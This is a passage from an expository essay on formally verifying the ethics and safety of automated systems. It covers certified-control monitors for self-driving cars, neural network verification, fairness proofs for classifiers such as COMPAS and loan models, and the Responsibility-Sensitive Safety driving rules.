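Each reading is evidence that a laser beam travelled the measured distance without hitting anything. If neighbouring beams are, for example, at most ten centimetres apart horizontally and vertically, any closer object both wider and taller than ten centimetres would have blocked one. The monitor needs no information about snow. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the readings from it, the monitor rejects the certificate because it has a gap. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches.

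The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code carries out the checks correctly. They then used an automatic solver to confirm, for up to 100 readings, that passing the checks rules out an obstacle of the stated size. They wanted a small monitor because verification took so much work. They cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which needed some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

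The guarantee has limits. A tall, thin pole could fit between the beams, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The monitor may also stop the car on a clear road if a bug in the controller produces a bad certificate, and sudden braking is dangerous on a motorway.

Ethical rules pose a further difficulty because a veto helps only if the system has an acceptable alternative. Arkin's ethical governor can veto an attack because holding fire is usually an option. The aircraft that is low on fuel has no such option. Someone still has to rank its possible landings, because a monitor that vetoed every harmful one would keep it in the air until the fuel ran out.

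### Reasoning about a neural network

Certified control guards against the neural network's mistakes without verifying the network. But sometimes the rule concerns the network itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a pipe-following underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to interpret its sonar, and researchers have verified properties of those networks.

A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a toy network with two such units, which decides how strongly a car should correct its steering. The input $x$ is the car's drift from the centre of the lane, from $-1$ at the far left to $1$ at the far right:

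$$h_1 = \max(0, x) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x) \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The rule is that the correction $y$ must never exceed 1.5.

One method is to calculate bounds. Over the whole range of inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the calculation treats the two units separately and allows both to be 1 at once, which cannot happen. Bounding is fast and never verifies a network that breaks the rule, but it often fails to verify one that follows it.

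Constraint solving is exact. The verifier writes the network as a set of equations, adds the condition $y > 1.5$, and uses a solver to look for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies all of them. The solver splits the problem into cases by which units are active. When the car has drifted right, only $h_1$ is active and $y = x$. When it has drifted left, only $h_2$ is active and $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which proves that no input breaks the rule, even though $x$ can take infinitely many values.

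Each additional unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, more than $10^{90}$. Practical tools therefore use bounds to settle as many units as possible and split only on the rest.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams ran their tools on hardware of equal cost and had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) summarises the next edition, which again compared tools for speed and for how well they scale.

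Benchmark networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 hidden units to image classifiers with millions of parameters. Large language models are far bigger. But verification tools have no single size limit, because the difficulty depends on the property as well as the network. A tool may be able to check whether tiny changes to one picture alter the label a large image classifier gives it, yet fail on a much smaller network when the property covers a wide range of inputs.

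Another obstacle, besides size, is specifying the correct output. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write down concisely what the output should be for each input. A verifier can prove that small changes to the pixels don't change the label "pedestrian", but it has no formula for whether the picture shows a pedestrian. Rules about forms with named fields, such as loan applications, are much easier to state.

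### What a learned policy ought to do

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to maximise a numerical reward. Designers often try to make the agent behave ethically by adjusting this reward, but that makes the trade-offs hard to see. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) instead state the obligations in Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, which they designed for agents in uncertain environments. One algorithm uses model checking to test whether an agent has the obligations its designers intended. A second modifies an existing policy until it meets them.

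The second algorithm goes beyond ordinary verification, which reports a fault and leaves the repair to the designer. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas demonstrated both algorithms on small grid worlds and on finite models that they describe as accurate abstractions of neural policies. A proof about such a model applies to the network only if the abstraction is accurate, so a designer who relied on the proof would have to vouch for the abstraction as well as the obligations.

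Ghosh and Smith reported much faster model checking in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025). They modelled an uncrewed aircraft that has to get past obstacles at an airport and take off. Their method labels actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, removes the transitions that involve a forbidden action, and passes what remains to a model checker. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each query took about 41 to 116 milliseconds.

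These times are not comparable with the three days that Bremner and colleagues needed, because each new obstacle adds a step to the model, whereas each new task for the robot multiplied the combinations. The queries are also easier to satisfy. Five of the six ask whether something happens on at least one path, such as the aircraft eventually taking off. A positive answer means that the aircraft can take off without doing anything forbidden, which is useful for planning, but not that its software will take that path. And since the method has already removed the forbidden actions, the check provides little evidence about a controller that can still perform them.

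### A moral question that no program can always answer

All these methods have succeeded on particular systems, but Englert, Siebert and Ziegler argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that no method can succeed on every system. In their example, an engineer of doubtful character has supplied the software for a railway switch. The software might, for some sequence of signals, send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot guard has the complete source code and unlimited time. It must let the engineer go if the software can never do this, and keep her in custody if it can. The code determines which action is right, but no program can work this out in every case.

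The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose a program $H$ could always decide this correctly. Then a programmer could write another program, $D$, that takes the code of any program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. $D$ then runs for ever if $H$'s output is yes and stops if it is no. When $D$ is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of $H$'s output, so $H$ is wrong about $D$ and cannot exist.

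For any program $B$ and input $y$, the engineer can write switch software that receives a string of $n$ signals, simulates the first $n$ steps of $B$ on $y$, and sends the trolley towards the workers only if $B$ stops within those steps. This software always finishes, in time roughly proportional to $n$. Yet there is a string of signals that sends the trolley towards the workers if and only if $B$ eventually stops on $y$. A guard that could always tell whether software is dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem.

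For the machine's own decisions, designers can avoid this problem by restricting themselves to systems for which such questions are decidable. The theorem covers all possible programs, with no limit on memory. Bremner and colleagues verified a component with a finite number of states, so the search was bound to end, though it took three days. Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle a search of its states would end too, but it could take longer than anyone can wait. In practice, designers are limited by the amount of computation required, and the successful projects reduced this by restricting the design to a handful of options and three results for each comparison.

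Englert and colleagues accept part of this. They note that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, since the theorem concerns the worst case. They also recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, although finding one may be impossible. Certified control relies on the same difference by requiring the controller to produce the evidence.

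The reply is weaker when a machine has to judge somebody else's software, as the guard does, because the designer can restrict the guard but not the programs it will meet. A guard that released the engineer only if she supplied a valid proof that her software is safe would never free a guilty engineer, but it would hold an innocent one who had no proof. A regulator who approves products can accept that kind of error, because the producer can simplify the software and apply again. The error is much harder to accept when it keeps a person in custody, and worse still in the military version of the story, where drones inspect the software of road convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. In these cases the restriction replaces the machine's original duty with a different one, and somebody has to choose which mistakes the machine will make.

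Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better. They worry that a government could use the theorem to dismiss a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem shows that every such program fails on some case, not that any particular failure is unavoidable. For any single piece of software, some program gives the right answer, and the machine's designer could have decided what it should do when it had no proof either way.

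## Can a system that classifies people be proved fair?

Fairness rules for software that decides on loans or screens job applicants are easy to write down, and since about 2016 researchers have been trying, with some success, to prove that programs satisfy them. But there are several reasonable rules, and a program that satisfies one may break another.

### Fair to each person or fair to each group

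*Individual fairness* is the requirement that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision. Let $s$ be the protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, $x$ everything else on the form, and $f$ the program's decision:

$$\forall x\ \forall s_1, s_2:\ f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2)$$

A single pair of forms that breaks the equation makes the program unfair, even if nobody has ever filled them in. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) adds two variants. One also treats people as alike if they differ slightly in other respects, such as by five years in age, which makes the rule harder to satisfy. The other applies the rule only to people the developer is interested in, such as loan applicants who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week in sales.

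*Group fairness* is the requirement that a rate, such as approvals or false alarms, be equal or close across groups. The commonest version, *demographic parity*, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{majority}]} \ge 1 - c$$

An American hiring guideline, the "80% rule", sets $c$ at 0.2. *Equal opportunity* applies the same comparison only to qualified applicants. Some researchers use the difference between the two rates instead of the ratio, and the choice can matter. If an employer hires 2 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another, the difference is only two percentage points but the ratio is one half.

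A program that never reads ethnicity satisfies individual fairness for ethnicity, because changing a field it does not read cannot change its decision. It may still hire one ethnic group at half the rate of another. Conversely, a program that favours men for sales jobs and women for nursing jobs, to the same extent, can hire men and women at equal overall rates while treating many individuals unfairly.

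### Proofs about a population

To prove individual fairness, a verifier has to cover every possible form. To prove group fairness, it also needs the frequency of each form. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, proposed supplying these frequencies with a *population model*, a short program that generates random applicants. They imagined that a government agency would publish one based on census data and that employers would have to test their software against it.

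*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) then presented their tool, FairSquare. In its running example, each applicant has an ethnicity, a college rank and years of work experience. College rank averages 25 (lower is better), and experience averages 10 years. The population model adds 5 to the college rank of minority applicants. The hiring program does not read ethnicity. It hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5.

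FairSquare combines the two programs into one logical formula. Every possible applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the formula marks out a region, such as the minority applicants who get hired. The probability of that outcome is the volume of the region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. Because the region has an awkward shape, FairSquare fills it with boxes, whose weighted volumes are easy to calculate. These boxes give a lower limit on the probability, and boxes in the rest of the space give an upper limit. The tool keeps adding boxes until the limits show whether the ratio is above the threshold. An outsider can check the result by confirming that each box lies on the correct side of the region's boundary and adding up the weighted volumes.

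With a threshold of 0.9, the program failed. Given the numbers in the model, it hires about 9 per cent of minority applicants and 19 per cent of the others. The researchers then changed the program to multiply experience by five, and FairSquare proved it fair. The changed program hires about 82 and 87 per cent of the two groups respectively. It passes partly because it hires so many applicants, so an employer with few vacancies could not use it.

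FairSquare was slow, and the largest neural network in its tests had only 37 parameters. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) describes VeriFair, a faster tool, first released in 2018, that gives up certainty. VeriFair draws random applicants from the population model and runs the classifier on each until it can decide, at a chosen level of confidence, whether the classifier is fair. With the chance of a wrong answer set at one in ten billion, it took 697 seconds to check a network with about 16 million parameters, although that network classified sketches of objects, not people. VeriFair may run forever if the true ratio is exactly at the threshold.

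Both tools depend on an accurate population model. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a program offers a job to anyone with more than five years' experience or a degree from a top-five college. Men in the model average 15 years' experience and women 10. The ratio of the women's offer rate to the men's is about 0.86, so the program passes the 80% rule. If the women averaged 7 years, the ratio would be about 0.68 and the same program would fail. An employer who relied on such a proof would need to know that its applicants resemble those in the model.

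### Searching for an unfair pair

Individual fairness can be checked without a model of the population. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, applies constraint solving to two copies of a trained neural network. Each copy receives the data of one hypothetical person, and the solver looks for a pair who differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions.

Fairify cuts the range of possible inputs into thousands of smaller parts to keep the number of cases down. Within one part, many units are always inactive, so Fairify can delete them without affecting the output. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify can also delete units that are almost always inactive. That changes the network slightly, so the proof covers the trimmed network, which the developer can deploy instead of the original.

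Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks from earlier research and from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models and data. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that Fairify proved 19 of them unfair and none fair, and left the other 6 undecided.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because a single unfair pair is enough to fail a network, and that pair may be very unusual. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises verifiers of this type because they cannot distinguish between counterexamples, so developers cannot tell which to address first. But some networks have many unfair pairs. When Zhang and Sun trained a network in the ordinary way to predict who would pass the bar exam, changing the student's gender changed the prediction for about 74 per cent of the test cases.

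### Building fairness in during training

Zhang and Sun avoid the search by starting with a fair network and trying to keep it fair while it learns. They begin with tiny random weights. An untrained network like this may give everybody the same answer, which makes it easy to verify. Fairify proved all six of their starting networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each.

In ordinary training, the software repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the errors on past records. If sex helps to predict the past decisions, these adjustments teach the network to use it. Zhang and Sun therefore scramble the protected attribute at random during training. When the attribute has two values, the software keeps the true one with probability

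$$\frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma} + 1}$$

and otherwise swaps it for the other. At $\gamma = 0$ this is a coin toss, so the network learns nothing from the attribute. Zhang and Sun calculate a value of $\gamma$ at which the adjustments that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

They compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones on six standard datasets. The table's second column gives the share of test cases in which changing the attribute left the ordinary network's decision unchanged. For their networks, that share was 100 per cent on every dataset.

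| Prediction task (attribute) | Decision unchanged, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (race) | 96.6% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank customer takes a deposit (age) | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| Credit risk (gender) | 87.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reoffending (race) | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Patient mortality (gender) | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
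| Passing the bar exam (gender) | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of about one percentage point across these six tasks. The loss was substantial only for reoffending, at almost five points. Training took about 2 per cent longer than usual.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main theorem shows that a fair network is *expected* to be fair after one more adjustment, and its proof assumes that the adjustments are small and that random variation shrinks towards zero. Small departures from fairness could therefore build up over thousands of adjustments. Zhang and Sun regard the finished network as proved fair and see no need to verify it again, but a cautious buyer would want to do so anyway.

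A simpler way to get individual fairness is to delete the protected attribute from the form. Zhang and Sun compare their method with four others but not with this one, so their figures do not show what the scrambling adds.

### Checking the records of COMPAS and a loan system

Courts in the United States have used a program called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025; latest version March 2026) uses a logic of duties, with added operators for time, to state five ethical properties for COMPAS and five for a loan prediction system. An automated solver checked the properties against public datasets of past decisions.

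| | COMPAS | Loan prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a | May assess anyone with prior offences: held | Must decide every application: held |
| b | Must assess people without using sensitive attributes: failed | Must approve anyone with a high enough credit score or income: held |
| c | Must not label people recidivists because of sensitive attributes: failed | Must treat similar applicants alike: failed |
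| d | Must not label anyone a recidivist who has no prior offences: failed | Must not base decisions on sensitive attributes: failed |
| e | Must let people labelled recidivists appeal: held | Must let rejected applicants appeal: held |

Priya T.V. and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical. The formulas do not support that conclusion, because several of them differ from the English descriptions. For loans, property (d) forbids the statement "if the applicant is a woman, the system approves her". In the logic they use, forbidding a statement is the same as requiring its opposite. With $\eta$ for "is a woman" and $\delta$ for "gets approved", this gives

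$$\neg P(\eta \to \delta)\ \equiv\ O(\eta \wedge \neg\delta)$$

Read literally, the formula requires every applicant to be a woman and to be refused. Any dataset that contains a man or an approved applicant would violate it. Properties (c) and (d) for COMPAS are written in the same form and have the same fault.

Other results follow from how the researchers matched their terms to the data. In property (b) for COMPAS, the term for "performs an assessment" refers to the column that records whether the person reoffended. Among the loan properties, the duty to decide every application requires only that the system approve or not approve, which is true of any records. In the data, applicants can appeal exactly when the system has refused them, so property (e) could not fail either.

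The most informative result is that property (c) failed for loans, which means that two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes got different decisions. But the formula does not include gender, so this failure alone cannot establish the gender disparity that the paper reports.

Priya T.V. and Rao do say that they checked recorded decisions, not the models that made them, and that their findings illustrate a method and are not claims about deployed systems. They could have caught these faults by checking the properties on a small invented dataset in which every decision was plainly fair.

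### Why the rules cannot all hold at once

In a better-known dispute over COMPAS, journalists at ProPublica reported evidence in 2016 that its scores were biased against black defendants. Much of the argument since has been about which errors to compare, and no tool can equalise all of them.

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend. Four rates describe how it performs in a group:

- the *base rate* $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend;
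- the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses;
- the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

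$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 50 and 30 per cent. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to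 be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The designer could adjust the tool so that both groups have a false positive rate of 20 per cent and still have a false negative rate of 40 per cent. But then 75 per cent of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 56 per cent in the second, so a judge could no longer assume that a flag means the same risk of reoffending for everybody.

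The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in her work on tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, risk scores cannot meet three conditions at once: a given score corresponds to the same level of risk in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

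No realistic tool can therefore meet a specification that demands all these equalities, however well it is trained. Allowing small differences between the groups helps if their base rates are close. With base rates of 50 and 48 per cent, the false positive rates in the example would be 40 and 37 per cent, which many people would accept. When the base rates are far apart, somebody has to decide which equality to give up. That is a choice between the interests of innocent defendants and those of people who rely on the score, and a proof cannot settle it.

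The base rates may be wrong. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the records will show a difference in reoffending that does not exist. Any proof that relies on those records will then be wrong about who was flagged unfairly.

### Certificates for a secret model

FairSquare and Fairify need the full details of the classifier, which companies often treat as a trade secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a string of data that fixes its model's parameters but hides them. Later proofs refer to this commitment, so the company cannot show one model to an auditor and use another on its customers.

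*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairness certificate for each customer. A bank, for example, would send an applicant its decision, a distance, and a proof that the distance is correct. If the applicant's other details changed by less than this distance, the decision would stay the same whatever the value of the protected attribute. To find the distance, the bank sets the protected attribute to each possible value, measures how far the applicant is from the nearest point at which the decision would change, and reports a lower limit on the smallest result. On a German credit dataset, in which the protected attribute was being a foreign worker, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units.

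Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, dealt with group fairness. Their system requires the approval rates of two groups to differ by no more than a published threshold $\theta$:

$$\left|\Pr[\text{yes} \mid a] - \Pr[\text{yes} \mid b]\right| \le \theta$$

The company proves this first on a test dataset and later on the decisions it has given real customers. Cryptographic records of each query prevent the company from altering those decisions before the audit. The auditor needs to check only a random sample, whose size hardly grows with the number of customers, so the audit remains practical. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the audit took an average of 9.7 seconds per query, and customers waited only a fraction of a second longer for their answers.

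*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made proofs for large networks faster by calculating a limit on the gap between two groups without running the network. The calculation uses the network's weights and a few aggregate statistics, such as how far the groups' average incomes differ and how much incomes vary within each group. The weights determine how much the network can magnify these differences in its output. The statistics could come from a census, and the result covers any set of people who match them. The proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds to produce, which the paper estimates is about ten thousand times faster than earlier systems.

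The limit in FairZK applies to the network's average output, a score between 0 and 1. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group score 0.9 and half score 0. Both groups average 0.45, but a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

Certificates about individual inputs now also cover larger networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving both fairness and *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the network's answer. The system produced robustness proofs for a network with 2.9 million parameters in 5 minutes, and a customer could check them in 10 seconds. The two properties are closely related, and FairProof reduces fairness to a series of robustness questions, one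 for each value of the protected attribute.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a certificate based on audit data known in advance need not hold for fresh data. Their remedy is to use audit data independent of both the model and its training data.

### Would a proof answer a discrimination claim?

American employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating people worse because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, which is using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group when the needs of the job do not justify it. British law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Individual fairness and group fairness do not match these legal categories very well, though individual fairness looks like a test for disparate treatment and group fairness like a test for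 disparate impact.

A proof of individual fairness would be good evidence that a program did not use a person's ethnicity directly, but it would not rule out *proxies*, which are other facts correlated with ethnicity. The hiring program in the FairSquare example never reads ethnicity, and so satisfies individual fairness, yet its use of college rank halves the hiring rate of minority applicants. Removing one obvious proxy may not help, since Bastani and colleagues observe that machine learning models often reconstruct an attribute that designers have withheld. If an employer chose college rank to keep minority applicants out, a court could also find disparate treatment, even though the program would still satisfy individual fairness.

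Some researchers try to deal with proxies by separating the routes through which an attribute can affect a decision. Bastani and colleagues give a formula under which gender must not influence a job offer directly but may influence it through job-relevant facts, such as a degree. A verifier can check this once somebody has listed the relevant facts, but the parties in a disparate impact case often disagree about which facts belong on the list.

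Demographic parity comes closer to the way lawyers measure disparate impact, and the 80% rule is an official guideline. But American agencies use it as a rule of thumb for spotting practices that deserve a closer look. A court may find against an employer whose ratio is above 0.8 if the gap is statistically reliable, and an employer with a lower ratio can still win by showing that the practice is necessary for the job. The court would also look at the people who actually applied, whereas a proof may be about a model of the population.

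Whether a program passes a fairness check also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose a program hires 80 per cent of minority men and majority women, but only 40 per cent of minority women and majority men, and that the four groups are the same size. Its overall hiring rate is then 60 per cent for men, for women, for minority applicants and for majority applicants. A verifier that checked sex and ethnicity separately would pass the program, but a minority woman would still have grounds for complaint because it hires minority women at half the rate of minority men.

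Making a system fair to groups can make it unfair to individuals. The employer in the FairSquare example could equalise its hiring rates by setting a lower bar for minority applicants, but two people who differed only in ethnicity could then get different decisions, which breaks individual fairness. The lower bar may also be illegal, because American law has forbidden employers since 1991 to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

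A failed proof of fairness may be more useful in court than a successful one. When Fairify finds a network unfair, it produces two completed forms that differ only in the protected attribute but lead to different decisions. If one of the forms matches a rejected applicant, the pair is direct evidence that the attribute made the difference in that person's case. But the applicant would first have to obtain the pair, and running Fairify requires the network's parameters, which the employer or its software supplier holds.

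## Can a car be proved to drive with due care?

Drivers owe other road users a *duty of care*, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against harming them. Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, after accidents, so the law gives designers no formula to check a car against. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

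"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" casts doubt on whether test driving could ever prove that a car is safe enough. It sets a target of making cars a thousand times less likely than human drivers to have a fatal accident, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. Simulation does not avoid the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts one program's crashes may be wrong about the next program, which might confuse human drivers in a way that nobody modelled.

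No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing if they steer into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee something weaker, that the car never *causes* a crash, and starts from five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way; do not take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
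5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Any mathematical version of these rules has to match human judgement, be possible to check, and not make the car too cautious. For example, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would never change lanes in heavy traffic.

### The safe distance

For the first rule, the car needs a gap that lets it stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the formula in this form, with slightly different symbols:

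$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
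- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap must be

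$$9 + 0.09 + 117.05 - 56.25 \approx 69.9\ \text{metres}$$

The proof begins with the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$ allows while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_r$. Because the front car brakes harder, it is the slower car from the moment the two reach the same speed, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The cars are therefore closest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps them apart at both moments.

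This extends to a whole journey by induction. While the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the cars cannot collide. When it shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the rear car must make RSS's *proper response*, which is to start braking at $b_r$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision and is followed by a safe one.

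Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. It calculates limits on its acceleration for each neighbour separately, and obeying the strictest limits satisfies them all. The researchers prove that if every road user followed the rules, nobody would collide.

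This theorem is about the rules, so somebody still has to prove that a particular car follows them. Hasuo considers this hard because driving software combines numerical optimisation with machine learning. He recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller would make the proper response whenever the gap was about to become unsafe. But each of the many kinds of situation, such as a junction or a merge, needs its own rule and proof.

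### How hard can the other car brake?

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the formula requires 81.1 metres, so a rear car that kept the proved distance of 69.9 metres would be about 11 metres short. If the rear car braked at only 4 m/s², it would hit the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. Braking at about 4.4 m/s² would avoid the crash, and the fifth rule would require this of a car that noticed the danger in time. A crash is therefore unlikely, but keeping the proved distance no longer rules it out.

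The rear car's own braking matters more. If a wet road cut it from 4 to 3 m/s² and nothing else changed, the necessary gap would grow by 39 metres, to about 109.

Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast criticised RSS on these grounds in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Weast also helped to write a software library for RSS. Braking depends on the slope, the road surface, the tyres and the state of the brakes. A car cannot measure all of these for itself, let alone for the vehicle ahead, and it may reach a patch of ice while that vehicle is on dry asphalt. If designers allow for the worst combination of conditions, the car has to keep gaps too long for ordinary traffic. Koopman and his co-authors suggest dividing the conditions into small sets, each with its own limits, so that the car keeps very long gaps only when it needs them. The proof then also assumes that the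 car can tell which conditions it is in.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Covering every emergency would mean putting no upper limit on $b_f$, and the formula would then treat every car ahead as stationary and require a gap of 126 metres at 30 m/s. Whoever sets $b_f$ therefore decides which emergencies a careful driver may ignore. This is the old question of reasonable care, but a regulator can answer it publicly before a crash, which seems better than letting each manufacturer choose privately.

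### Who is responsible for a crash?

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. When one car runs into another from behind, the rear driver is usually responsible, but if the front car rolled backwards down a hill, the front driver is. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light, a car that can still stop must do so, even though its own light is green. If the car was already too close to stop, it is not responsible, and it did not have to slow down beforehand in case somebody stepped out.

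Courts may expect more than RSS requires. German traffic regulations require drivers to behave towards children and older people in a way that excludes any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. RSS lets the car assume a maximum speed for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. If a child runs out faster than that, the car is not responsible under RSS, but a German court might well find that it should have been driving more slowly. A regulator could bring RSS closer to the court's standard by setting a higher assumed pedestrian speed for streets near schools.

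Under RSS, a crash involving a hidden vehicle can leave nobody clearly responsible. On a motorway, a car may follow another at a safe distance while the leader blocks its view of a stationary car ahead. The leader swerves around the stationary car at the last moment, but the follower has traffic alongside, cannot swerve, and hits it. RSS allowed the follower to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it, so the follower did nothing wrong. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether it can be blamed. A court would have less difficulty, because a driver can cause a crash without touching another vehicle.

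To prevent such crashes by itself, the follower would have to assume that every leader hides a stationary car, which again requires a gap of 126 metres at 30 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that hidden vehicles cause no collisions if all road users follow the rules, but the proof is of little help on roads where some people break them.

Hasuo expects the rules to show who is liable for an accident, but that does not settle whether a court would accept compliance with them as a defence.

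### Crashes between other cars

RSS compares the car with one neighbour at a time, so it leaves out crashes between two other vehicles, even if the car provoked them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) object to this omission in *Algorithmic Ethics*. If a car keeps braking for no reason, the driver behind has to brake too, and the next driver may run into that second vehicle.

They translated part of RSS into a deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. In this logic, an agent ought to bring something about if each of its best available actions guarantees it, whatever anyone else does. The fourth and fifth rules were too vague to translate.

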